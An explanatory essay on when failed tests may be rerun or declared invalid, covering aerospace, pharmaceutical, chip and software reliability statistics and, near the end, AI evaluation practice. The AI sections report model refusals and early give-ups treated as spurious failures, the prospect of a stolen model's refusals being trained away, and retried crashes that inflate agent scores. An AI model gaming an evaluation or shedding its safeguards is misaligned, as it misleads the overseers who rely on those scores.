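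The standard also lets lower-level tests replace part of a higher-level test. If a manufacturer has already put every circuit board in a unit through thermal cycles, it can skip up to half of the unit's own cycles. The board with the fewest equivalent cycles sets the limit. For example, if three boards have been through three, seven and ten cycles, the unit gets credit for three.

Welch explains that the conditions for this credit were a response to contractors who had asked for credit after testing only a couple of the boards in a unit, had run tests with the power off, or had not reported the failures. Under the rules, the boards must be powered during testing, and the manufacturer must report every anomaly. Engineers must also assess whatever the board tests left out, such as connecting cables and parts bolted to the case.

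*Tailoring of SMC-S-016 (2014), Test Requirements for Launch, Upper-Stage, and Space Vehicles* (Welch and McCarthy, 2020) extends the idea to units with a long record of reliability. A new copy of such a unit may need only 10 acceptance cycles instead of 14 if it is made in the same factory, with the same tools and processes, and without a long gap in production. The reduction does not apply when the design has changed enough to need qualifying again. The document does not change the rules on retesting.

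### The Artemis dress rehearsals

NASA had to make a similar decision about a procedure after the SLS Green Run. In the "wet dress rehearsal" for Artemis I, the team planned to fuel the rocket on the launch pad, count down to 33 seconds before liftoff, reset the clock to ten minutes, and count down again to about nine seconds. Equipment faults and a hydrogen leak cut short three attempts in April 2022.

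On June 20 the team filled all the tanks for the first time, but hydrogen leaked from a fitting at the base of the rocket. Controllers kept the leak data out of the ground computer so that they could practise more of the countdown, which stopped with 29 seconds left. The team missed the start-up of the hydraulic units that steer the boosters, the second run through the end of the countdown, and the flow of hydrogen that chills the main engines before ignition.

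NASA judged that the rehearsal had met about 90% of its objectives and did not repeat it. A few days later it ran the boosters' hydraulic units by themselves on the pad, a targeted rerun of one missed step. It did not do the same for engine chilling. The first launch attempt, on August 29, ended because one engine appeared too warm, a reading NASA later blamed on a faulty sensor. A large hydrogen leak stopped the second attempt on September 3. After replacing the seals, the team ran a fuelling test that included engine chilling but not the final countdown. Artemis I launched on November 16.

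The August launch attempt shows the risk of accepting an incomplete test, because a step that the rehearsal had missed stopped the launch. The consequences were fairly small, though, because every launch countdown includes the missed steps and controllers can stop it before the engines light. The launch attempt itself therefore served as the rerun. After a satellite launches, its owners have no similar chance to catch a badly connected cable.

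Before Artemis II carried four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, NASA repeated the full countdown rehearsal after one repair but not after another. A hydrogen leak stopped the first rehearsal, in early February, with just over five minutes left in the countdown. NASA gave up its February launch dates, replaced the seals and repeated the whole rehearsal, which reached its planned end. NASA then returned the rocket to its assembly building to fix a problem with the flow of helium to the upper stage, and launched without a third rehearsal.

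Both decisions make sense if a rerun should address whatever is still in doubt. After the leak, the team had to check the new seals and had not yet practised the last five minutes. By the time of the helium repair, it had practised a complete countdown, so the doubt was mostly about one system. However, moving the rocket to the building and back could have disturbed other connections. Satellite customers have the same worry about reinstalling a unit.

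### Credit that expires

American pilots can also repeat part of a test, but only for a limited time. The practical test for a pilot's certificate covers several areas of operation, such as takeoffs and landings, navigation and emergencies. Under 14 C.F.R. § 61.43, an applicant who fails one area fails the test, but keeps credit for the areas already passed if they complete any further training the failure made necessary and pass the rest within 60 days. The same limit applies if bad weather or a problem with the aircraft interrupts the test. After 60 days, the applicant must retake the whole test.

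The limit probably exists because flying skills fade without practice, although the regulation gives no reason for it. A good landing in March is weaker evidence of the same pilot's skill by September. Extra training in one area probably won't make a pilot worse at the others, so it is reasonable to let the earlier passes stand for a few weeks. The main threat to a satellite's earlier passes is that someone opens the vehicle and disturbs what worked, whereas a pilot's earlier passes can become unreliable just because time has passed.

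A fixed 60-day limit is crude, because an applicant who flies every day loses the credit on day 61, while one who has not flown for 59 days keeps it. But it lets the examiner check a date instead of estimating how much each applicant has forgotten.

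## The case for counting every attempt and lengthening the test

Under full repetition or a targeted rerun, a repaired system can pass with no more clean trials than a system that never failed. Once the rerun is clean, the earlier failure no longer affects the verdict. Littlewood and Wright object that a failure is also evidence about the whole system. It may point to careless development or an overly complex design, and repairing one fault doesn't change either. They therefore still count the failure after the repair and require a longer test.

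Their method needs operational testing, which the ten-step test provides only if the engineers run the whole sequence many times under realistic conditions.

### The same test again

In Littlewood and Wright's reactor example, each simulated emergency is a "demand" on the shutdown software. The target of fewer than one failure in 1,000 demands was modest for a safety system, because a simpler secondary system that used no software backed up the shutdown software. The licensing process relied on qualitative arguments, but the utility volunteered a statistical demonstration as well. It would run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the number needed for 99% confidence that the software met the target.

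If a demand failed, the utility would have to repair the software, because no regulator would license a reactor with a known fault in its safety software. In theory the utility could keep testing without a repair, since one failure in 6,636 demands also supports the claim at 99% confidence. The regulator proposed treating the repaired software as a new system that must pass the original test. This looked cautious because it gave no credit for the demands that passed before the failure.

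It also took no account of earlier failed attempts. A system that fails exactly once in 1,000 demands, just short of the requirement, has a 1% chance of passing one test. If its makers can try again after every failure, the chance that it passes at least one of ten tests is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%. Each attempt ends at the first failure, so ten attempts would take fewer than 10,000 demands on average. With no limit on attempts, such a system will eventually pass even if nobody fixes it.

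Rejecting every system that fails once would be a poor alternative, because a system five times better than the requirement, with one failure in 5,000 demands, would still fail the first test about 60% of the time. The regulator needs a rule that lets good systems pass after a failure without allowing bad ones unlimited restarts that ignore earlier failures.

### How much longer the test becomes

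Littlewood and Wright use Bayesian statistics. Let p be the unknown probability that the software fails on a demand. They start with a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Each clean demand multiplies the weight on a given value of p by (1 − p), and each failure multiplies it by p. After r failures in n demands, the weight on each value is therefore proportional to

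p^r × (1 − p)^(n − r)

This is a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and n − r + 1. The system passes once 99% of the distribution lies below p = 0.001.

With no failures, the share above 0.001 is 0.999^(n + 1), which first falls below 1% at 4,602 demands. The conventional formula has n in place of n + 1, so it gives 4,603. With one failure, the share above 0.001 is

0.999^(n + 1) + (n + 1) × 0.001 × 0.999^n

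and the required total rises to 6,635. With two failures it is 8,402. To find out how much testing remains, the evaluator subtracts the demands already run.

| First failure occurs on demand | Further clean demands required |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

By this standard, the regulator's proposal is therefore too lenient if the failure comes before demand 2,033. A second failure extends the test again. If the software fails on demand 1,200, it needs another 5,435 failure-free demands. If it then fails after 2,500 of those, it has run 3,700 demands in total and needs 4,702 more without a failure.

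The result depends only on the total number of demands and failures, not on their order. This helped in the reactor case, where it was convenient to run the demands in batches, such as all the pipe breaks together. The first failure in a batch might not have come first in a random order, so the testers must finish all 4,602 demands before they apply the rule. One failure then adds 2,033 demands, and a second failure during that extension adds 1,767 more.

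### Predicting the next demands

Littlewood and Wright prefer a different rule. They object that a late failure can make the second test shorter than the first. They also point out that 99% confidence in a failure rate below one in 1,000 leaves a 1% chance that the rate is higher, by an unspecified amount. A reactor's owner cares more about whether the software will work the next time it is needed.

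Their second rule requires a high enough probability that the system will handle its next m demands without a failure. With a uniform prior and n demands already handled without a failure, this probability is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 4,602 such demands, the software has a 99% chance of handling the next 46 and an 82% chance of handling the next 1,000. Littlewood and Wright use such pairs of m and probability as requirements so that every version of the test starts at the same length. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a definition of the same form for language models, the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure.

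After one failure, the probability becomes the product of two fractions:

n/(n + m) × (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

For the product to stay at 99%, each fraction has to be about 99.5%, which takes roughly twice as many demands.

| Failures | Total for the bound on the failure rate | Total to predict the next 46 demands | Total to predict the next 1,000 demands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
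| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 | 9,681 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 | 14,766 |

Even if the first failure comes on demand 4,602, the software must handle at least 4,627 further demands without failing. Littlewood and Wright prove that the test after a failure is always longer than the one before it.

The two rules diverge because of how they treat the mean of the Beta distribution, (r + 1)/(n + 2), which is the system's expected failure rate given its record. A system that passes the first rule has an expected rate of 0.00022 if it never failed, 0.00030 if it failed once and 0.00036 if it failed twice. The first rule therefore accepts systems with increasingly high expected failure rates, as long as the evaluator is 99% sure that their true rates are below the limit. The second rule, based on predicting the next 46 demands, keeps the expected rate at about 0.00022.

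The prediction rule should also satisfy a regulator who wants full repetition, because it requires more failure-free demands after the repair than the original test did. The first rule doesn't guarantee this. If the failure comes on demand 4,602, the repaired version needs only 2,033 failure-free demands, which by themselves show with 99% confidence only that the failure rate is below 2.3 per 1,000.

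### What the rules assume

Both rules treat p as unchanged by the repair, so they give no credit for removing a fault. Littlewood and Wright defend this by arguing that nobody knows how much the fault contributed to the overall failure rate. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

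This defence is weaker for a fault that an operational test has just found, since random demands tend to reveal the common faults first. Giving no credit is safe but probably wastes some testing. One way to give credit is to use a reliability growth model, which projects the trend in failures from one version to the next. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests such models for building confidence in a new version, although it requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software.

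A more serious problem, which Littlewood and Wright admit, is that their model doesn't allow for a repair that makes the system worse. The longer test under the prediction rule still gives some protection against this, even though the calculation leaves the risk out.

The rules also assume that demands are independent. This is reasonable for a reactor, where emergencies are far apart and the system restarts between them. In other systems, one failure may make another more likely. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with a separate probability of failing again immediately after a failure. If that probability is 50%, failures come in groups of two on average, with longer failure-free stretches between groups. A system that fails on one demand in 1,000 overall would then pass the 4,602-demand test about 10% of the time instead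 of 1%.

Dependence between observations is a particular concern for language models. Zhao lists conversation history and the service's shared state as possible causes, and warns that 2,000 dependent observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones.

### Starting from beliefs that an assessor can defend

A uniform prior is convenient, but few engineers would believe it, because before the test begins it gives the reactor software only one chance in 1,000 of meeting its target. With a more optimistic prior, confidence in the software could come from the assessor's assumptions instead of the test results. Lorenzo Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and colleagues developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs but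 gives the least confidence in the final claim.

Suppose an assessor has good reason to be 90% confident that the reactor software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The worst prior for a clean test then puts 90% of the probability at exactly one in 10,000 and 10% just above the limit of one in 1,000. After n clean demands, the odds that the software meets the requirement are

9 × (0.9999/0.999)^n

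These odds reach 99 to 1, or 99% confidence, after 2,663 clean demands. An assessor who starts at 50% confidence needs 5,103, more than the original test required.

The same calculation applies to self-driving cars on a much larger scale. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, consider how to show that such cars cause no more deaths per mile than the average American driver. A conventional analysis requires 275 million miles without a death for 95% confidence. That falls to 69 million for an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the average driver. The reduction depends entirely on having evidence for that 90% confidence.

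Even 69 million miles is a lot to drive before selling a car, so Bishop and colleagues suggest making a smaller claim first. A company could run a small fleet as long as the predicted chance of an accident over a limited period, such as the next year, is low enough. As the clean record grows, it could extend the period or add cars. This resembles Littlewood and Wright's second rule, which also predicts a limited amount of future operation instead of bounding the failure rate for all time.

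After a failure, conservative inference can require far more testing. The worst prior is now one in which good software is almost perfect, because almost perfect software would be very unlikely to produce the observed failure. To limit this effect, the assessor must justify a minimum failure rate. In the reactor example with 90% initial confidence, the total number of tests needed after one failure rises to about 9,300 with a minimum of one failure in a million demands and to about 16,200 with a minimum of one in a billion, while without any minimum no amount of testing is enough.

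Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find a similar result for a monitor that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. After one failure, no number of further correct decisions restores 95% confidence if the assessor knows which kind of failure occurred but has set a minimum only for the total failure rate. This is because, under the worst prior, a good monitor almost never fails in that way. If the assessor sets separate minimums for false alarms and missed hazards, a finite number of correct decisions is enough.

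An assessor who knows only that some failure occurred can recover confidence in either case. Salako and Muhammad warn that a record with missing details can therefore support a stronger claim than the full record would. The infinite answer also shows a risk of vague priors, since it comes from a possibility that the assessor didn't exclude and might not find plausible.

### Carrying evidence across a repair

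In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021), Salako, Strigini and Zhao note that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, accepts evidence of past use only from an identical system under identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does. They propose that the assessor estimate the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one.

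Even certainty on this point doesn't justify using the old version's probability distribution as the prior for the new one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that this shortcut is too optimistic. A repair might turn a terrible system into a poor one, which is more likely than a terrible one to survive the next test. In one of the paper's examples, the shortcut gives an expected failure rate of 0.000083 after 10,000 clean demands, while the worst case is 0.000138. The 1997 rules take the same shortcut by starting the repaired version with the distribution left by the old one.

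Earlier successes can reduce confidence in a repaired system if the assessor is less than certain about the repair. In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) found that a longer clean record for an old self-driving car can reduce confidence in the new version. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident that the new car is at least as safe as the old one. The worst prior can put the remaining 10% on the case where the old car is excellent and the new one is not. The better the old car's record, the more likely that case becomes.

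The problem disappears if the assessor can defend a stronger belief, which Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call unconditional improvement. Under this belief, the probability that the new version is at least as safe as the old one doesn't depend on how safe the old one is. An engineer might argue this for a design change that fixes a known weakness and adds nothing else. A longer clean record for the old version then always raises confidence in the new one, but only up to a limit. If the assessor is 90% confident in the repair, even an endless clean record can't raise confidence in the new version above 90% before anyone tests it.

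For the reactor, with a development goal of one failure in 10,000 demands, an assessor with 90% trust in the change would still need 2,663 failure-free demands afterwards to reach 99% confidence. An assessor with 95% trust would need 1,834. Checking the repair carefully may therefore save more testing than collecting more data on the old version would.

These calculations assume that the old version never failed, which isn't true after a failed test, so they can't simply replace Littlewood and Wright's rules. The savings can also be small when the assessor makes only the weaker claim. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving with the same software. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer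 ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

### Whether the plan for stopping matters

Suppose two laboratories test identical software. The first decides at the start to run 6,636 demands and allow one failure. The second plans to run 4,603 demands without a failure, but sees one on the 1,000th demand and extends the test to 6,636. Both finish with one failure in 6,636 demands.

A Bayesian draws the same conclusion from both laboratories' results. For any value of p, the probability of seeing a particular sequence with one failure is p × (1 − p)^6635, whatever the testers planned. The likelihood ratio between any two values of p is therefore the same for both laboratories, so what the testers would have done if the results had been different isn't evidence about the software.

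A frequentist judges the procedure by how often it would accept a bad system. The first laboratory would accept a system exactly at the limit 1% of the time. The second would accept the same system 1% of the time after the original test and another 0.6% after the extended test, for a total of 1.6%. If the laboratory keeps extending the test under Littlewood and Wright's first rule, the total reaches about 3.8% by the tenth attempt, and given unlimited time the system is certain to pass.

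Their preferred rule does much better. With a requirement to predict the next 46 demands, a system at the limit has only about a 1.05% chance of ever passing, however many times the testers extend the test. Each failure adds about 4,600 demands to the required total, but a system at the limit fails about once every 1,000, so the requirement soon grows far beyond the number completed. Someone who cares about false acceptance could use this rule without accepting the Bayesian argument for it.

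The remaining disagreement is about what the 99% should mean. For a Bayesian, it is the probability that this system meets the requirement, given the record and the prior, so it may be wrong if the prior is wrong. The frequentist limit on false acceptance applies even to a supplier whose systems are all slightly below standard. A regulator has good reason to want that protection, especially when suppliers can decide whether to keep trying. A Bayesian analysis also needs the complete record, so using one does not justify reporting only the last, clean run.

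*An optimal statistical testing policy for software reliability demonstration of safety-critical systems*, by Tal, Bendell and McCollin, shows how a tester might respond to a rule that allows fresh starts. The tester has a deadline and wants to maximise the chance of passing. After a failure, the tester can continue towards a longer target or fix the software and restart the count. In the paper's example, the target for 95% confidence is 2,995 hours without a failure or 4,742 hours with one. The model assumes that a fix doesn't change the failure rate, so the only benefit of fixing the software is that the earlier failure no longer counts.

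A frequentist can allow fresh starts by dividing the permitted risk among them. The first version gets half of the 1%, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. For the reactor, the first version would need 5,296 clean demands, the second 5,989 and the third 6,682. The total chance of accepting any bad version stays below 1%, no matter how many versions the makers submit. This adds 693 demands at the start and another 693 after each failure, but the tester doesn't have to assume that the repairs are harmless.

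### Extending a test with e-values

The statistician Peter Grünwald and others have developed a more flexible method based on e-values. An e-value works like the winnings from a fair bet. The evaluator starts with a score of 1 and bets against the hypothesis that the system is unacceptable. If that hypothesis is true, the average score can't exceed 1, however the evaluator bets, and the chance that the score ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. The evaluator can therefore check the score after every trial and stop or continue at will.

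For the reactor, the evaluator could bet that the software fails once in 5,000 demands instead of once in 1,000. Each clean demand multiplies the score by 0.9998/0.999, a gain of about 0.08%. Each failure multiplies it by 0.0002/0.001, or one fifth. For software at exactly the limit, the average multiplier is

0.999 × (0.9998/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.2 = 1

Worse software has an average score below 1. Reaching a score of 100 takes 5,754 demands without a failure, and each failure adds about 2,010 demands to that number, whether it comes early or late.

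The evaluator must choose each bet before seeing the result it applies to. Betting that the software never fails would reduce the clean test to 4,603 demands, but one failure would then multiply the score by zero. The regulator's original test makes this extreme bet, so it cannot continue after a failure.

The table compares the rules for a system that stays at exactly the limit through every repair.

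| Rule | Clean demands needed if nothing fails | Chance of passing within ten attempts | Chance with no limit on attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the same test | 4,602 | 9.6% | Certain |
| Lengthen to bound the failure rate | 4,602 | 3.8% | Certain |
| Lengthen to predict the next 46 demands | 4,602 | 1.05% | 1.05% |
| Restart with divided risk | 5,296 | At most 1% | At most 1% |
| Continue an e-value | 5,754 | At most 1% | At most 1% |

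A repair also complicates the e-value. If the evaluator carries the score from one version to the next, a score of 100 is evidence that at least one version met the requirement, but that might have been the old one. To make a claim about the repaired version alone, the evaluator has to reset the score to 1 and divide the permitted risk, as with ordinary tests.

*PACE* (2026) applies e-values to AI agents that repeatedly modify themselves. Before accepting an update, it compares the new agent with the current one on the same tasks, adding tasks until the evidence is strong enough. Fixed-size tests worked equally well when the improvement was obvious, but small ones missed slight improvements and large ones wasted effort. *PACE* limits the chance of a false acceptance for each update separately, so at a 5% limit, an agent that proposed 100 useless updates could still have up to five accepted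 on average.

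## When a failed run may be declared invalid and run again

Full repetition, targeted reruns and longer tests are all responses to valid failures. After an invalid run, the team only has to repeat that run, so it can save testing by having a failure declared invalid. Under Littlewood and Wright's first rule, a failure on the last demand of the reactor software's test adds 2,033 demands. If the software's makers can show that the simulator caused the failure, they have to repeat only that demand.

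Anyone who wants to pass a test therefore has a reason to blame the test. Sometimes they will be right, because instruments malfunction and servers crash. It is difficult to let them correct real mistakes without also letting them discard every result they dislike.

### The Barr case

American drug regulators and a generic drug manufacturer disputed this in *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (1993). After several critical inspections, the government asked a federal court to make Barr suspend or recall many of its drugs. Part of the dispute was about what a company should do when a laboratory test of a batch gives a result outside the permitted range, which is often 90% to 110% of the labelled strength.

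The government argued that any bad result fails the batch unless the company can invalidate it. Barr argued that a batch fails only if further testing confirms the result. Judge Alfred Wolin called the government's position extreme because it would reject a batch over one bad tablet in a million. He did not accept Barr's practice either.

In Wolin's view, the right response depends on what caused the result. The analyst may have miscalculated or used a faulty instrument, in which case the result is not evidence about the drug. Or the problem may have occurred in production, because a worker made a mistake (such as leaving out some of the active ingredient) or because the process itself is flawed (such as too short a mixing time). Only production problems count as failures of the batch. The company must therefore look for the cause before it retests anything. The analyst and a supervisor must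 review the notebook, calculations and instrument, and record in writing what they checked.

If investigators find a laboratory error, a limited retest replaces the first result. If they find a production fault, a retest is suspect, because the first result was genuine and more testing cannot improve the drug. Often they find neither. Wolin accepted that small influences on a test can leave no trace, but he required more retesting in that case.

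Barr's fixed procedure for an unexplained result was to have two more analysts each test the same sample. Barr released the batch if both new results and the average of all three were in range. A government expert pointed out that results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass. Barr's own statistician testified that two good retests were not enough to discard a bad result. Wolin rejected the procedure but did not set a required number of retests, reasoning that the right amount depends on the history of the product and the batch. However, a company must decide beforehand when retesting will stop, and reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory then.

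An article in BioPharm International calls the judge's conclusions "peculiar" and blames them, together with FDA's later actions, for turning a minor quality control problem into a major one. The opinion leaves unclear how many retests a company should run, but it does place the burden of an unexplained failure on the company. A later consent order, reported by the trade newsletter Pink Sheet, applied the same principle. For certain products, Barr had to report every out-of-range result to FDA, including those with no known cause, unless it had clearly documented a laboratory error.

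### Why a passing retest does not erase the first result

*Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) contains FDA's current advice on chemical tests of drugs. In the first stage, the laboratory looks for a cause in its own work, preferably before discarding the test solutions. If the analyst suspects a brief instrument malfunction, the laboratory can inject the same solution again. A normal second reading is strong evidence, though not proof, that the instrument malfunctioned. If the first stage finds no clear error, the company must widen the investigation to production and may retest part of the original sample, often with a second analyst at least as experienced as the first.

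The company should set the maximum number of retests in advance, based on how variable the test method is, and should not change it after seeing the results. FDA inspectors had found companies that retested until they got a passing result and then ignored the failures, which is called "testing into compliance". FDA also recommends that analysts stop as soon as they notice an obvious error, such as a spilled solution. Otherwise, they could wait for the result and blame the error only if the test failed.

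When the laboratory finds no error, all the results count. Suppose that a good batch fails a single test 1% of the time and a bad batch fails it 80% of the time. One failure then has a likelihood ratio of 80 to 1 in favour of "bad", and one pass has a ratio of 0.99/0.2, or about 5 to 1, in favour of "good". After a failure and one passing retest, the evidence still favours "bad" by about 16 to 1. Barr's two passing retests would reduce that to about 3 to 1, and it would take a third to favour "good". If the laboratory can show that the first result came from a broken instrument, however, that result favours neither hypothesis, and only the retests count as evidence.

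These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the retests are independent, which they may not be if they share a sample or an instrument. Even so, letting one pass cancel one failure makes sense only if passes and failures are equally informative, and they are not in a reliable test of a drug that is usually good.

FDA also restricts averaging. If a batch with a lower limit of 90% strength gives 89%, and two retests give 90% and 91%, the average of 90% looks like a pass, but the retests tend to confirm that the strength is right at the limit. Results of 80%, 85% and 105% also average 90%, but they vary so much that the test itself may be unreliable. FDA therefore wants the company's quality unit to see each result separately. A company may average repeated measurements during an investigation only if it did the same in the original test.

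Statistical outlier tests can't justify invalidating a failing result either, at least in chemical testing. They can show that a result is far from the others, but not why. If the tablets vary in strength, the outlier may be an accurate measurement of a bad tablet.

FDA gives one example in which a company might release a batch despite an unexplained failure. The first result is 89.5%, and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The laboratory finds no error, production records look normal, the process has a good history, and other tests of the batch agree with the retests. With the invented rates above, seven passes after one failure would favour "good" by about 900 to 1. The failure stays on the record, but other evidence outweighs it. This is close to Littlewood and Wright's position, although FDA relies on judgment instead of a formula to weigh the evidence.

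### "No test" rulings

Some military specifications have a separate verdict for invalid runs. *MIL-R-8236F* covers inertia reels, which lock a crew member's shoulder harness in a crash. A reel that misses any requirement fails the test unless the cause is one of the conditions that justify a "no test" verdict, so an unexplained miss counts as a failure.

The manufacturer has a strong incentive to ask for a "no test". After a failure, it must notify the government within 24 hours, analyse the failure, propose a correction and wait for written approval before it tests again. If the run is declared a "no test" instead, the manufacturer can explain the cause by telephone, get verbal permission to resume and submit the paperwork later. To guard against abuse, the specification gives the decision to the government. Testing should stop until the government's representative agrees with the "no test"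 classification, and the final report must describe the incident in full.

Once the government agrees, the manufacturer repeats the affected test and continues the sequence, normally with the same reel. If the invalid test loaded or damaged the reel, the manufacturer has to use a new one and may have to repeat all the earlier tests on it.

*MIL-DTL-24403/1F(SH)*, a specification for welding materials, lists the acceptable reasons for declaring a failed test invalid. They are a badly made test weld, a badly prepared specimen, an equipment malfunction, and a flaw in the specimen that does not suggest a defective product. The last reason is broad, so the specification excludes cracks, ruptures, flakes and clusters of pores from it. A failed test may be repeated only once on these grounds, and the manufacturer must report the result and the reason for it on the product's certificate.

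However, these excuses apply only to failures. A badly prepared specimen might also pass when a proper one would have failed, and the retest rules don't prompt the manufacturer to check for that.

### Chips that fail in a dirty socket

Chip makers retest failures much more freely. According to the trade publication Semiconductor Engineering, factories test each packaged chip by pressing it into a socket, and dirt or poor alignment can spoil the electrical contact and make a good chip fail. Factories therefore retest failed chips automatically at least once. Most of the chips that pass a retest do so after someone reinserts them or moves them to another tester, which suggests that poor contact caused the first failure.

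Retesting only the failures is reasonable when the fault, such as a poor contact, can make a good chip fail but will seldom make a bad chip pass. Retesting the passes would then reveal little.

This argument doesn't extend to chips whose performance is close to the limit. Keith Schaub of Advantest America, which makes test equipment, describes the retesting of packaged chips as "almost like test until pass". He defends it where the measurement is at the edge of what the tester can do, since many of the failed chips are good. But measurement noise can also make a bad chip pass. Stéphane Iung of Synopsys, a chip design software company, warns that a factory that retests many times is in effect widening its limits. A chip just outside the limit with a 30% chance of passing each test has a 66% chance of passing at least one of three. Bad chips that pass the first test by luck are not retested.

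Factories usually cap the number of retests, for example at three. They can also track how often each kind of failure goes away on a retest. If only 5% of chips with a certain failure recover, the failure is probably real, and the retests cost more than the recovered chips are worth. Too many retests also cause new invalid failures, because each insertion wears the socket and leaves debris in it.

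### Crashes and refusals in AI tests

AI evaluators face both of the chip makers' problems. A server crash can make a capable agent fail, just as a dirty socket can make a good chip fail. Agents also vary from run to run, so some will pass on a second attempt only by luck.

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines that separate "real" failures from "spurious" ones. A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when a model reasons badly about a difficult technical idea. A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Crashes and scoring bugs are always spurious. METR also counted ethical refusals as spurious, along with cases where the agent gives up with plenty of its budget left. In the final test, evaluators could fix a spurious failure and rerun the task,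 patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

The FDA would never let a drug company count a spoiled test as a pass, but METR was trying to avoid scores that were too low, because false acceptance in its setting means judging a dangerous model to be harmless. It wanted to know what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, since someone might steal the model and train away its refusals. METR therefore warned against using discretion over reruns to lower the score, and treated a significantly lower score after such reruns as evidence of gaming. It described its recommendations as informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation with them.

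Whether a refusal counts as an ordinary failure depends on the purpose of the test. It does if a company is choosing a model to do its accounts and the model refuses to do them. But if the test is meant to find out whether a stolen model could help with a cyberattack, a refusal leaves that question unanswered.

Evaluation software handles crashes more mechanically, since it can detect an error but not determine the reason for it. According to UK AISI's *Handling Errors*, Inspect, a widely available package from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), stops the whole evaluation at the first task that produces an error, unless the evaluator chooses to tolerate a certain number or percentage. It does not retry individual tasks by default. Evaluators can turn on retries and set a limit, and UK AISI's *inspect eval-retry* describes an option to score a task that still has an error after its last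 retry. The command for running a set of evaluations is more lenient, with a default limit of 10 retry attempts according to UK AISI's *inspect eval-set*.

These defaults matter because many evaluators will never change them. LangChain, which sells tools for building AI applications, documents a riskier approach. The evaluator sets the software not to log runs that end in errors, then reruns the missing examples and adds them to the same experiment. This saves time after a network fault, but a reader of the finished experiment could not tell how many runs had crashed.

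Government guidance is still quite general. NIST, the American standards agency, announced a draft called AI 800-2 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and took comments on it until March 2026. In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' AI institutes, built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Under this guidance, evaluators who find a problem should document it, consider whether to rerun the affected portions, and record what they did. They should also keep full logs, label each log as coming from a debugging run or a final run, and read transcripts, especially those of failed or odd runs. The guidance doesn't cover who should decide whether to rerun or how many reruns are acceptable.

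A run can be invalid even if no error message appears. A company that hosts a model may serve a compressed version of it or format its input wrongly, so that the model runs normally but performs worse than it should. The International Network suggests comparing early results with published scores to catch such problems.

### When the memory limit is part of the test

An agent can also cause a crash itself. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic ran the same model on the same tasks under six different resource limits. Under the strictest, the system killed a run as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount.

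| Resources allowed | Runs lost to infrastructure errors | Change in success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | Within the noise |
| No limit | 0.5% | Up 6 percentage points |

Tripling the resources prevented most of the crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Raising the resources further increased the success rate by almost 4 points but reduced errors by only 1.6, so much of the improvement must have come from runs that would not have crashed under the tighter limit. With more resources, agents could install large software packages and use methods that were impossible before.

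On one statistics task with a tight memory limit, some models run out of memory installing a standard set of data tools before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and finish. It would be odd to call the failed runs invalid if the models must work on a small machine, but if they must solve the problem on whatever machine a customer has, the limit is a fault in the test.

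Retrying such crashes can badly inflate the score. Suppose an agent uses a method that exceeds the memory limit and crashes on half its attempts, and a method that stays within the limit and works 80% of the time on the other half. The agent succeeds on 40% of its attempts, but an evaluator who retries every crash until a run finishes will report 80%.

Anthropic recommends guaranteeing each task a set amount of memory and killing the run only at a higher limit, with the two levels chosen so that scores at both are about the same. Terminal-Bench 4.0 follows this method and gives every task eight hours, so that leading models rarely or never run out of time. The remaining errors are mostly refusals and answers that exceed the model's output limit. More computing resources would not prevent refusals, so someone still has to decide how to interpret them.

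### A hundred tasks and ten crashes

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes 60, fails 30 and crashes on 10. The evaluator doesn't know what would have happened on those 10.

| Treatment of the 10 crashes | Calculation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 60 out of 100 | 60% |
| Leave them out | 60 out of 90 | 66.7% |
| Count them as passes | 70 out of 100 | 70% |

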